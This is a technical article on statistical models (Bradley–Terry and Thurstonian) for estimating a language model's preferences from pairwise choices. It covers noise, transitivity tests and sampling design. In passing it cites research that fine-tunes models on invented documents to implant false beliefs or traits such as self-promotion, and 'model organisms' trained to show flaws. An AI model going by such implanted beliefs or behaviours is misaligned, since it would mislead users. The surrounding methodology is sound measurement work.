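One argument for the simpler model is that the lower score reflects a real difference in behaviour. The kayak wins 68% of its comparisons against these opponents, while the steady outcome wins 83%. When every outcome is compared with every other equally often, ranking by Bradley–Terry score is the same as ranking by total wins, which is easy to explain and check. But the score doesn't show why the kayak won less often, because a steady outcome with a mean of 1 would receive nearly the same score.

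The lost information is still in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted choice shares. The kayak's residuals are −14, −15, −8, +10 and +27 percentage points. The fitting rule makes each outcome's residuals add up to zero, so their average is uninformative. The researcher has to list them by the strength of the opponent and look for a change of sign.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops a formal test that can supplement this inspection. It applies to models in which a single score per item determines all the probabilities. In one of the paper's experiments, a Thurstone model fitted the top nine items well, but the misfit grew as more items were added and was significant from 21 items upwards. With 500 outcomes, a researcher should probably expect some misfit and ask how large it is. A rejection does not show that unequal variances are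 the cause, since cycles would also produce one.

### Outcomes that never lose

Maximum likelihood gives no finite score to an outcome that wins every comparison, because raising the score always makes the observed wins slightly more probable. Likewise, if 50 catastrophes lose every comparison with 450 pleasant outcomes, the outcomes within each group can still be ordered from the data, but the estimated distance between the groups can grow without limit. Software seldom reports this clearly. It stops when further steps improve the fit too little, and prints a large score that depends on its stopping rule.

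Near-deterministic choices make the problem common. In the adaptive design of Mazeika and colleagues, each outcome is compared with about 36 others on average, with 20 answers per pair, for a total of 720 answers. If the best outcome has a log-odds advantage of 8 in every comparison, it has a 79% chance of never losing. With an advantage of 6, the chance is 17%. Comparing closely matched outcomes helps, because it produces more upsets, in which the model picks the outcome it usually rejects. Collecting answers at temperature 0, as Zhou and Ackerman did, makes the problem worse, because repeating a question then produces no upsets.

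Giving each outcome its own variance does not keep the scores finite, because raising an unbeaten outcome's mean still increases the likelihood. Token probabilities keep the scores finite as long as the comparisons link all the outcomes. A probability of 0.999 counts as 0.999 of a win for one outcome and 0.001 of a win for the other, so even the preferred outcome in each pair takes a small loss.

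For sampled answers, the usual remedy is a penalty on large scores. A ridge penalty subtracts

(λ/2) · Σ θx²

from the log-likelihood, where λ controls its strength. This gives the same estimate as a Bayesian analysis whose prior treats each score as a normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The penalized function has a single finite maximum whatever the answers are. It also fixes the zero point, since the penalty is smallest when the scores average zero.

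The penalty has to supply the information missing from the data. If an outcome has won all 100 of its comparisons against opponents with scores of 0, its estimated score is about 3.4 with a prior standard deviation of 1 and about 5.2 with a standard deviation of 3. The change in prior alone lowers the predicted chance of a loss from 3.4% to 0.6%. Scores near the top and bottom of a ranking are therefore less trustworthy, and researchers who report them should also report λ.

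### Decisiveness before and after fine-tuning

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, use an equal-variance Thurstonian fit to detect damage from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They study synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on invented documents to change what it believes or how it behaves. Developers usually train the finished assistant directly. Nutter and colleagues instead propose "grafting", which means training an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant.

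Their preference test borrows its design from Mazeika and colleagues but fixes σ at 1 for every item. They give no reason for that choice. The test covers 500 items and 12,500 adaptively chosen comparisons, in five rounds that give each item five partners. The order of presentation is random, and the researchers read the answer probabilities from the model instead of sampling letters. From the fitted utilities they compute a choice probability for all 124,750 pairs, at least nine-tenths of which the model never saw, and then calculate

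μ-decisiveness = average of |2 · P(x over y) − 1|

The measure is 0 if every pair is even and 1 if every choice is certain. Nutter and colleagues report it multiplied by 100:

| Language model | Before fine-tuning | Usual procedure | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The fine-tuned figures for Qwen and Llama are averages over four trained behaviours, such as self-promotion or concern for animal welfare. The DeepSeek figures come from one behaviour and one training run. For Qwen, the fall from 65.3 to 33.4 means the favoured item in an average pair wins 67% of the time instead of 83%. Training Qwen to believe five false claims lowered the score to 30.6 under the usual procedure, while grafting left it at 60.1.

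These are large changes, but several things can lower μ-decisiveness. Halving all the utility gaps produces the same choice probabilities as doubling the noise, so a lower value could reflect either weaker preferences or noisier answers. μ-decisiveness can also be low when the answers are decisive but inconsistent. If a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each with 90% probability, the best-fitting utilities are equal and μ-decisiveness is zero. Nutter and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the chance that three separate choices form a cycle, which is 73% in this example and 25% for coin tosses. A stronger order effect after fine-tuning would also lower μ-decisiveness, and they note that their confidence intervals do not correct for order effects.

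The shared σ also makes it unclear whether fine-tuning has made every item a little noisier or made a few dozen items very erratic and left the rest alone, because the equal-variance model fits a narrower spread of utilities in both cases. This hardly matters for a general warning that a model is damaged, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to find which preferences had changed.

μ-decisiveness comes from Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), a research note by Tan and colleagues on model organisms, which are language models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular flaw. Almost every organism had lower μ-decisiveness than the model it came from. Among ordinary models, the score tended to rise with capability, though not steadily among the most capable. Tan and colleagues write that their measure follows *Utility Engineering*, whose model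 has a separate variance for each outcome, but they do not state whether their own fit kept those variances. It probably used a shared σ instead, because Nutter and colleagues describe one and reused the note's software and 500 items, although they could have changed the fit.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) supports this with a different kind of evidence, finding that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. The loss of consistency after fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to come only from the equal-variance assumption.

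### Ratings of tasks and values

The Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's 2025 safety report for the model, summarizes Claude Opus 4's task preferences with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The model chose between pairs of tasks, and its clearest preference was against harmful ones. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry curve with a different unit, so one Bradley–Terry point equals about 174 Elo points. If a model chooses the kayak over the horse 70% of the time, the kayak's score is 147 Elo points higher. Anthropic set the score for opting out to zero, so a positive score means that the model would usually choose the task over opting out.

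A later Bradley–Terry experiment gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten of the same tasks, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The signs of the ratings agreed between the two models and between free-text and fixed-format answers, but the sizes often differed. In a shared-noise model, a noisier answer format shrinks every rating by the same factor, even if the underlying preferences are the same. A researcher can test for this by checking whether the ratios of rating differences are the same in both formats. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so the ratings of those tasks were imprecise.

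A single noise scale is most useful when there are few comparisons per outcome. A researcher who signs as Tim fitted Bradley–Terry models to a data set by Zhang and colleagues (2025) containing 43,960 questions, each of which puts two values in conflict, such as legal justice and the sharing of experience. A grader had scored how far each language model's response expressed each value, and Tim treated each question as a contest between the two values. The fit includes a bias term because a question's wording may favour one of them. With 3,302 values in the data set, each appears in only about 27 contests per language model. Fitting a separate variance for each value would have raised the number of free parameters from about 3,300 to 6,600.

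Tim repeatedly fitted the model to 90% of the contests and predicted the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.6% and GPT-4o at 63.9%. A single ranking of values therefore predicts little for o4-mini and GPT-4o, but we can't tell from the fit whether the cause is noise, dependence on context or the sparse data.

Tim also checked the scores against longer conversations, in which an automated auditor probed 20 pairs of values in four language models. The higher-scoring value tended to be more prominent in those conversations too, and agreement was better when the gap in scores was large. "Dramatic craft" scores 7.10 higher than "narrative restraint" in Grok-4, but only 1.73 higher in GPT-4.1-mini. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these gaps into win probabilities of 99.9% and 85%, without a separate noise estimate for either value.

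## Choice patterns that tell the two models apart

Residuals can suggest that one outcome is noisier than the rest. Choices among three outcomes give a more direct check, because models with one noise scale rule out some combinations of choice probabilities that the free-variance Thurstonian model allows. Both kinds of model rule out certain other combinations.

### Three forms of stochastic transitivity

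Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers i to j and j to k also prefers i to k. Stochastic transitivity extends this idea to choices that vary from trial to trial. It applies to any three outcomes for which P(i over j) and P(j over k) are both at least one half, and it has three forms:

| Form | Requirement for P(i over k) | Minimum when the other two are 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one half | 0.5 |
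| Moderate | At least the smaller of the other two | 0.6 |
| Strong | At least the larger of the other two | 0.8 |

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter moderate form, in which P(i over k) must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. He and Natenzon point out that no finite data set can distinguish the two versions.

The Bradley–Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models both imply the strong form, because in each the choice probability rises with the gap between two scores. If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i's score is at least as high as j's, and j's is at least as high as k's. The gap between i and k is the sum of those two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and P(i over k) is at least as large as both P(i over j) and P(j over k). This holds for any curve that rises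 with the gap, so replacing a logistic link with a normal one won't let the model fit a violation. Tversky and Russo proved more generally in 1969 that the strong form is equivalent to "simple scalability", which means that each outcome has one number and the choice probability rises with the first outcome's number and falls with the second's.

The free-variance model does not imply the strong form. Let i have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, let j have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and let k have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2:

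| Pair | Gap between means | Standard deviation of the difference | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| i over j | 1 | 3.01 | 0.63 |
| j over k | 1 | 0.28 | 0.9998 |
| i over k | 2 | 3.01 | 0.75 |

The strong form requires at least 0.9998 in the last row. Given only the first two rows, Bradley–Terry predicts that k will beat i about once in 8,400 trials, but k beats i once in four trials.

Whether a noisy outcome can cause a violation depends on its position in the triple. Here i has a higher mean than j but beats k less often than j does, which is possible in the free-variance model only if i has the larger variance. Similarly, an outcome at the bottom of a triple can cause a violation if it is noisier than the one in the middle. A noisy outcome in the middle causes none. For example, if i and j exchange standard deviations, the first two probabilities are both 0.63 and i virtually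 always beats k, so the strong form holds.

Bradley–Terry still fails badly on those three probabilities, since it predicts 0.74 for i over k. Satisfying the strong form is therefore not enough to support it. Luce showed in 1959 that the Bradley–Terry formula is equivalent to a much stricter product rule:

P(i over j) · P(j over k) · P(k over i) = P(i over k) · P(k over j) · P(j over i)

Under this rule, choosing once from each pair is equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction. When the standard deviations are exchanged, the left side is nearly zero and the right side is 0.14. The equal-variance Thurstonian model also breaks the rule, but only slightly. If the first option is chosen over the second 60% of the time, and the second over the third 60% of the time, the two sides are 0.110 and 0.111.

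### Why the moderate form holds in both models

The moderate form holds in the free-variance model because the standard deviations of the differences behave like distances. Write dij for √(σi² + σj²), the standard deviation of the difference between the draws for i and j. Then

dik = √(σi² + σk²) ≤ σi + σk ≤ dij + djk

The first inequality holds because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is never longer than the other two sides together. The second holds because dij is at least σi and djk is at least σk. Together they give the triangle inequality.

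Now let m be the smaller of (μi − μj)/dij and (μj − μk)/djk. Neither is negative, because i beats j and j beats k at least half the time. It follows that μi − μj ≥ m·dij and μj − μk ≥ m·djk. Adding these gives

μi − μk ≥ m(dij + djk) ≥ m·dik

so (μi − μk)/dik is at least m. Since Φ is an increasing function, P(i over k) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.

Halff proved the result in 1976 for any model that divides a utility gap by a distance and turns the ratio into a probability. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved the converse, that every set of choice probabilities satisfying their version of the moderate form has a model of this kind that reproduces it. The class, which they call "moderate utility", includes Thurstonian models with correlated draws, as long as the correlation is not perfect.

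A violation of the moderate form is therefore evidence against both the shared-noise models and the free-variance model. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example with probabilities of 0.9 for the first two pairs and 0.6 for i over k, which no means and variances can produce if the draws are independent. A cycle, in which k beats i more than half the time, violates even the weak form.

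Cycle counts, a common check on language models, can't distinguish the two models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models they tested. Both the equal-variance and the free-variance model predict few cycles when choices are decisive, so this result is evidence for a common ranking but gives no information about the noise.

The moderate form rules out many patterns that the weak form allows. Suppose that i ranks above j and j above k, and that the probabilities of choosing i over j, j over k and i over k all differ. Of the six possible orders of size for those probabilities, the weak form allows all six, the moderate form four and the strong form two. With five outcomes, He and Natenzon calculate that the moderate form allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that the weak form allows.

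### Other causes of a strong violation

People and animals often violate strong stochastic transitivity while satisfying the moderate form. In an experiment that He and Natenzon describe, female túngara frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in only 69%. Either unequal variances or differences in how easy the options are to compare can explain such a pattern.

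Tversky and Russo demonstrated the second explanation with rectangles. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger in area than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but 67% when the shape was different. They split evenly between the two equal ones. The strong form would require 85% in both comparisons.

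A free-variance fit can reproduce these three figures by giving the differently shaped rectangle a large variance. A fourth rectangle, with that different shape and the same extra area as the largest one, would test this explanation. If similar shapes are easy to compare, people should pick the fourth rectangle over the other rectangle of that shape about 85% of the time. If the different shape is noisy instead, they should find this comparison hard too, and a free-variance model that fits the first three figures can predict at most 69%.

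Researchers could run the same test on a language model by comparing a kayak with a kayak and paddle, and a horse with a horse and saddle. The test is worth running because outcome sets in this field contain many similar pairs, such as two sums of money. If the language model consistently chooses each improved version over its original but still shows no clear preference between the kayak and the horse, a statistical model with correlated draws is more suitable than one with a separate variance for each outcome.

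Mixed preferences are another possible cause. Si discusses an experiment on snacks in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. A free-variance model can match these figures if Fruit Snacks has a very large variance. The same figures would also arise if each person always followed a fixed ranking, with 58% of people ranking the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% ranking them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% ranking them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% ranking them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. Pooling a language model's answers to several wordings of a question could produce a similar pattern if the wordings led to different rankings.

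Sampling error also produces apparent violations. Suppose Bradley–Terry is right and the true probabilities are 0.60 for i over j, 0.60 for j over k and 0.69 for i over k. With 20 answers per pair, the observed share for i over k falls below the larger of the other two shares about a third of the time. A researcher therefore needs to compare the number and size of the violations with simulated data from a shared-noise model, as Chawla and colleagues did when they rejected the strong form for language models. They counted Mazeika and colleagues' model among those rejected, but the test does not apply to that model because it has separate variances.

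The choice of pairs can also hide real violations. A strong violation shows up most clearly when one pair in the triple is lopsided, as j and k are in the worked example. The adaptive sampling of Mazeika and colleagues favours pairs with similar means, so it tends to skip the comparison that would reveal a violation. It also leaves most triples without data for all three pairs. If the 8,965 pairs had been drawn at random, only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million triples would have been complete.

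### Scoring two fits on the same choices

Comparing the predictions of two complete fits uses all the data, including pairs that belong to no complete triple. The researcher should fit both models to some of the pairs and score them on the rest. All the answers about a pair must go to the same side of the split. A pair may have a peculiarity that neither model describes, and if its answers were split, the more flexible fit could score better by reproducing that peculiarity. Chawla and colleagues do this with five folds, assigning each pair to one fold at random and using each fold once as the test set.

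Accuracy is a poor way to choose between the two models because, as noted earlier, it depends only on the order of the fitted means. Outcome Y from the earlier example shows how much it can miss. The equal-variance fit predicted that Y would win 99%, 82% and 3% of its trials, and the true figures were 83%, 69% and 31%. The table scores that fit, the true free-variance model and a rule that always predicts 50%:

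| Score | Equal-variance | Free-variance | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners predicted correctly | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None predicted |
| Mean squared error of the probabilities | 0.042 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Log loss per answer | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred. The equal-variance fit gets every winner right, yet its log loss is worse than that of predicting 50% every time, because it gives probabilities of 1% and 3% to events that happen 17% and 31% of the time. Its squared error is still better than that of the 50% prediction, because squared error penalizes confident mistakes less heavily than log loss does. If an event with a predicted probability of 0.0002 occurs once, that answer alone adds 8.5 to the sum being averaged in the log loss. A few random answers can therefore dominate the log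 loss, so it is sensible to report squared error as well.

When separate variances change the order of the means, the affected pairs are closely matched. The equal-variance fit moved Y's mean from 1 to 0.66, so it predicts the wrong winner only against opponents with means between those values. If such an opponent has a standard deviation of 0.5, Y's true win rate against it is between 50% and 57%. Even at 57%, the opponent would win a majority of 20 sampled answers about one time in five, and the researcher would then count the wrong prediction as correct.

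Zhou and Ackerman held out whole pairs, between 459 and 701 in each area, but judged their fits by accuracy. They also gave each option half a vote whenever a language model's answer was unreadable. This keeps every pair in the data but moves choice shares towards one half, so a free-variance fit may assign a large σ to an outcome that the language model often refuses to judge. A fair comparison should model refusals separately, or at least check whether the result changes without them.

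The free-variance model also has more parameters, so some of its better fit will come from chance. Scores on held-out pairs already account for this, because a parameter that fits only noise makes new predictions worse. A researcher who has to fit and score the models on the same data needs an explicit penalty for extra parameters. Under the Akaike information criterion, the log-likelihood must rise by more than one for each extra parameter. With 500 outcomes, the free-variance model has 499 extra parameters, so for 179,300 answers (20 for each of 8,965 pairs) it must lower the log loss by about 0.003 per answer. The Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty grows with the number of answers, requires about 0.017. Both criteria assume that the answers are independent given the model. The twenty answers for each pair violate this assumption when they share that pair's peculiarities, so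 the held-out comparison is safer.

### A test for models with shared noise

A held-out comparison shows which model predicts better, but both may fit badly. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* gives a formal test of whether a shared-noise model fits the data. The test covers models of the form P(i over j) = F(wi − wj), where w is an item's score and F is a curve the researcher chooses in advance. Despite the paper's title, it does not cover the free-variance model.

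The test has three steps:

1. The researcher splits the answers for each pair into two halves and fits the scores to the first half.
2. The second half provides an estimate of the squared distance between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. If i wins Z of the k answers for a pair, and the fitted probability is F, the pair contributes Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F² − 2F·Z/k.
3. The researcher simulates many data sets from shared-noise models and computes the same total for each. If the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, the test rejects the model.

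The first term in the second step corrects for sampling error. Suppose i wins 8 of 10 answers and the fitted probability is 0.9. The squared difference is 0.01, but the pair contributes −0.008 after the correction, because the share of wins in ten answers often differs from the true probability by more than 0.1. When every item is compared with every other, the smallest departure that the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k is the number of answers per pair, so collecting four times as many answers per pair halves it.

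The experiment mentioned earlier, in which the misfit grew with the number of items, used chatbots from the LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two responses. The votes are people's judgments about language models, so they don't show whether a language model's own choices have shared noise. Even with 21 chatbots, the result depended on how the votes were split, since only about 60% of the random splits gave a total above the threshold.

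A researcher using the test on a language model's choices would have to deal with two of its assumptions. The test treats "i against j" and "j against i" as separate comparisons that should give the same result, so a strong order effect could lead to rejection even if the noise is shared. The theory also assumes that the researcher fixed the set of pairs before seeing any answers, which rules out adaptive sampling.

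The researcher could test whether unequal variances could explain a rejection by putting the free-variance model's fitted probabilities into the same formula and simulating a new threshold from that model. If the misfit disappears, unequal variances are enough to explain the rejection. If it remains, the data contradict both models. The paper's guarantees do not cover this extension, because its proofs require the same curve F for every pair.

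### Published comparisons

No published study appears to have fitted both a free-variance Thurstonian model and a shared-noise model to the same language model choices and compared their predictions. Chawla and colleagues score their models fairly, but all of them are versions of Bradley–Terry. Nutter and colleagues fix σ at 1 and do not report what happens when it varies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares Bradley–Terry with a Gaussian model that has a separate variance for each response, but its models learn to predict which responses people prefer, not which options a language model chooses.

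Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a term for position bias to the choices of 20 language models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between questions to answer. The 200 questions were in ten categories, and the 900 pairs gave each question only nine opponents, far too few to estimate a variance for every question. Each category, however, had 180 comparisons. A separate σ for each category would also have a natural interpretation, because a category that mixes attractive and unattractive questions should be less predictable than a uniform one.

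The GPT-5.1 choices in *How AI Systems Think About Education* would suit a full comparison of the two models better. They cover every pair, so they include the lopsided pairs and complete triples that adaptive sampling misses. There are also 102,960 answers, and the Thurstonian model would have only 143 more parameters to estimate from them than Bradley–Terry.

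## Whether choice data can pin down the variances

A free-variance fit can predict held-out choices well even if the data leave many of its variances uncertain. Some sets of comparisons do not identify the variances, meaning that even unlimited answers to those comparisons would not determine them uniquely. Other sets do identify the variances, but each answer gives so little information about them that a realistic sample yields only rough estimates.

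### Counting parameters

The free-variance Thurstonian model has 2n − 2 free parameters for n outcomes. If every outcome meets every other, the data supply n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities:

| Outcomes | Free parameters | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 500 | 998 | 124,750 |

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* gives the same count and concludes that at least four stimuli are needed. With four, estimating the parameters uses all the pairwise choice proportions, so testing the model's fit requires at least five.

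Three outcomes are too few to determine the variances because different variances can produce the same three probabilities. Suppose i, j and k have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. The model then chooses i over j 76% of the time, j over k 76% and i over k 92%. Means of 3.16, 1.34 and 0 with standard deviations of 2, 1.62 and 1 give the same percentages. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity among three outcomes can rule out equal variances, but it can't determine their values.

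Having enough choice probabilities is necessary to identify the variances, but not sufficient. If all the means are equal, every choice probability is one half whatever the variances are, so even 124,750 probabilities identify none of the variances. Similarly, if the language model values a group of outcomes equally, comparisons within the group contain no information about those outcomes' variances, which have to be estimated from comparisons with outcomes outside the group.

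Choices do not determine the unit of the scale, so only the ratios between variances have meaning. In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt identify Thurstone's Case III, the free-variance model with independent draws, by fixing one mean at 0 and one variance at 1. If the data poorly determine the variance that is fixed at 1, all the other estimates will rise and fall together from one sample to the next. Setting the average standard deviation to 1, as Thurstone did in 1932, avoids this.

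### The independence assumption

The count also assumes that the draws for different outcomes are independent. Thurstone saw that the problem would be insoluble if each pair had its own correlation, because every new equation would add an unknown. A correlation shared by all pairs adds only one parameter, which raises the minimum from four stimuli to five.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example in which different variances produce the same choices because the draws are not independent. Three outcomes with independent draws and variances of 1 produce the same choices as three outcomes with variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and covariances of 0.125 between the first two, 0.375 between the last two and 0 between the first and third. The choices depend only on the variance of each difference. For the first two outcomes this is 0.75 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 2, the same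 as for the independent draws, and the other two pairs also give 2. If draws can be correlated, one outcome can therefore have twice the variance of another and the choices can still be the same as if the variances were equal.

*Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (Tsai, 2000) derives all the covariance structures that are equivalent to Case III and to Case V, the equal-variance model. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt illustrate this with rankings of four career areas by 57 Spanish psychology students. Case V fits the rankings adequately, but so does a model with correlated utilities and variances of 1.6, 3, 1.6 and 3.2. They conclude only that the data are consistent with independent preferences.

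The independence assumption can also be false. In the same paper, 294 students chose one car from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven compact cars. Case III, which assumes independence, did not fit the data, but a model with free covariances did. Software would still have reported seven variances for Case III, but they would probably have reflected some of the dependence.

### Which comparisons are informative

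Suppose now that the draws are independent. To see which pairs help to estimate σx, write s for √(σx² + σy²), so that z = (μx − μy)/s and the choice probability is P = Φ(z). Differentiating with respect to σx gives

∂P/∂σx = −(σx/s²) · z · φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For an evenly matched pair z is zero, so a small change in σx has no effect on the choice probability. For a very lopsided pair φ(z) is nearly zero, and the effect vanishes again. Wang and colleagues, who need a bound on z · exp(−z²/2) for a proof about moment estimation, show that it peaks at z = 1. This corresponds to a choice probability of 0.84.

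The most informative pairs are somewhat more lopsided than that, because the observed share for a lopsided pair also varies less by chance. The information per answer is the squared effect divided by the variance of one answer:

I(σx) = (σx/s²)² · z²φ(z)² / (P(1 − P))

For given variances, this peaks near z = 1.6, where P is about 0.94. Information about the gap between the means, by contrast, is greatest for even pairs. The table gives both as percentages of their maximum:

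| Choice probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about σx | 0% | 7% | 26% | 57% | 92% | 100% | 64% | 18% |
| Information about the gap | 100% | 98% | 90% | 77% | 54% | 40% | 11% | 2% |

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* recommends giving extreme proportions less weight because they measure the distance between two stimuli less reliably. That is right for estimating the means, but a researcher who discards pairs with extreme proportions, or never collects them, loses most of the information about the variances.

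The information an answer gives about σx also depends on the opponent's noise, through the factor (σx/s²)². If σx is 1, an answer against an opponent with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives nearly four times as much information as one against an opponent with a standard deviation of 1.

Estimating an outcome's variance also requires opponents at different distances from it, preferably on both sides. If x beats an opponent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in 94% of trials, x could have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A second opponent with mean 1 and the same standard deviation barely helps to distinguish these cases, because x would win 80% of the time in the first and 87% in the second. An opponent with mean 3 helps much more, because x would win 29% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second. The best and worst outcomes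 in a set have opponents on only one side, so their variances are harder to estimate than those of outcomes in the middle.

Twenty answers per pair give only a rough estimate of a variance. Suppose x has a mean of 2.2 and its opponent a mean of 0, both have standard deviations of 1, and everything except σx is already known. If x wins 19 of 20 trials, the implied σx is 0.89. It rises to 1.39 if x wins 18 and to 1.87 if x wins 17. In 29% of samples x wins all 20, which makes a σx above about 1.8 unlikely but is compatible with any smaller value, including zero.

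When all of an outcome's results are one-sided, the bounds don't determine its variance, and the reported value depends on the software's starting values, limits or priors. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) makes the corresponding point about utilities, such as the utility of an outcome that never loses.

### What adaptive sampling does to σ

Mazeika and colleagues' fitting loop mostly selects pairs with similar fitted means. This helps with the ranking, but the table shows why it is a poor way to learn the variances.

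We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the means of 500 outcomes are spread evenly from −3 to 3 and that all the standard deviations are 0.57. The favoured outcome then wins about 90% of trials in an average pair, close to the figure for GPT-4o. In the closest tenth of pairs, which the loop is more likely to select, it wins between 50% and 65% of trials. An answer about one of these close pairs gives about three times as much information about the means as an answer about a random pair, but only about a seventh as much about the variances.

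Each outcome is compared with about 36 others, two of them from the initial random graph. If the other 34 come from the closest tenth, the standard error of a typical σ is about 37% of its value, and a 95% interval runs from roughly half the estimate to twice the estimate. If all 36 were random, the standard error would be about 16%. These figures treat every other parameter as known, so the real errors are larger. However, the loop also compares pairs with wider gaps, because it uses up the closest pairs and its early estimates of which pairs are close are often wrong. These comparisons improve the estimate of σ.

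A researcher could estimate σ more precisely without collecting more answers by changing how pairs are chosen. Replacing ten of the 34 close opponents with opponents against which the favoured side wins about 94% of the time would reduce the standard error of σ to about 17%, but would raise the standard errors of the means by about a tenth.

Pseudolabels, the confident predictions that the software reuses as data, do not supply the missing comparisons. After 8,965 pairs are sampled, 115,785 remain. The ones that qualify for a pseudolabel are the lopsided ones, where real answers would be most informative about σ. If the software records the predicted winner as certain, the refit will tend to reduce the variances or widen the gaps between means. If it records the predicted probability instead, the estimates should hardly change, but they will look more precise than they are. Noisier outcomes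 also receive fewer confident predictions, so pseudolabeling could exaggerate any differences in variance in the earlier fit.

### Robustness checks on the means

Mazeika and colleagues did test whether their utilities depend on incidental features of the prompt. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they repeated the procedure:

- in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean;
- with altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and with typing errors;
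- with different wordings of the question;
- with different labels for the options, such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B";
- after long, unrelated logs from software engineering tasks.

The fitted utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. Across temperatures the correlations exceeded 0.99, but GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers per prompt.

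These correlations all compare fitted means, not variances, so the checks are good evidence that the ranking is stable but no evidence about σ. The temperature check would miss even a large change in noise, because multiplying every value in one list by a positive constant doesn't change a correlation. If a higher temperature doubled the noise for every outcome, and the fitted means all halved as a result, the correlation would still be 1.

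The sensitivity to the number of answers is a concern for the variances, which are harder to estimate than the means and probably change more. The seven language versions already provide seven fitted values of σ for each outcome, so this could easily be checked by correlating the values between versions, without new answers from any language model.

### Why rough variances may still be useful

Defenders of separate variances can accept most of this and still have a good reply. With 500 outcomes the model is heavily overidentified, with many more observed probabilities than parameters. Even the adaptive design supplies 8,965 pairs for 998 parameters. Defenders can argue that the variance of a single outcome, such as a kayak, need not be estimated precisely if separate variances make the predicted choice probabilities more accurate overall.

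Thurstone's 1932 study supports them. He asked 250 high-school pupils in Chicago which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, using all 78 pairs of 13 nationalities. He estimated the dispersions by converting each proportion to a z-value and measuring how widely each nationality's z-values varied across its opponents. A narrow spread indicates a large dispersion, for the same reason that the kayak's row was flatter than the horse's. The method is approximate and assumes that the dispersions are not too unequal, a restriction that Burros and Gibson (1954) later removed.

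Thurstone's predicted proportions missed the observed ones by 0.0355 on average with equal dispersions and by 0.0249 with separate dispersions. He measured both on the data he had used for fitting, so the more flexible model should show some improvement. But with 250 answers per pair, sampling error alone produces an average miss of about 0.02. The equal-dispersion model missed by clearly more than chance would explain, while the separate-dispersion model came close to 0.02. Thurstone nevertheless called the errors in the individual dispersions "undoubtedly large" and trusted only their order of magnitude.

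Whether the reply works for language models depends on how much the true variances differ. Suppose each estimated standard deviation has a standard error of 37%. If the true standard deviations typically differ from their average by 20%, using the estimates introduces more error than ignoring the differences, so the equal-variance model should predict better. If they typically differ by a factor of two, the estimates are well worth using, even though they are rough. No one has published a measurement of this spread for a language model.

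Better predictions would justify the extra parameters as a group, but not the claim that the language model is unusually inconsistent about a particular outcome.

### Checks that would decide it

A recovery study is the most direct test. The researcher chooses means and variances, simulates answers from them, runs the whole procedure including the adaptive selection of pairs, and compares the fitted variances with the true ones. One simulation should give every outcome the same variance. The fitted variances will still differ, and their spread shows how much of the variation in the real fit could be due to chance.

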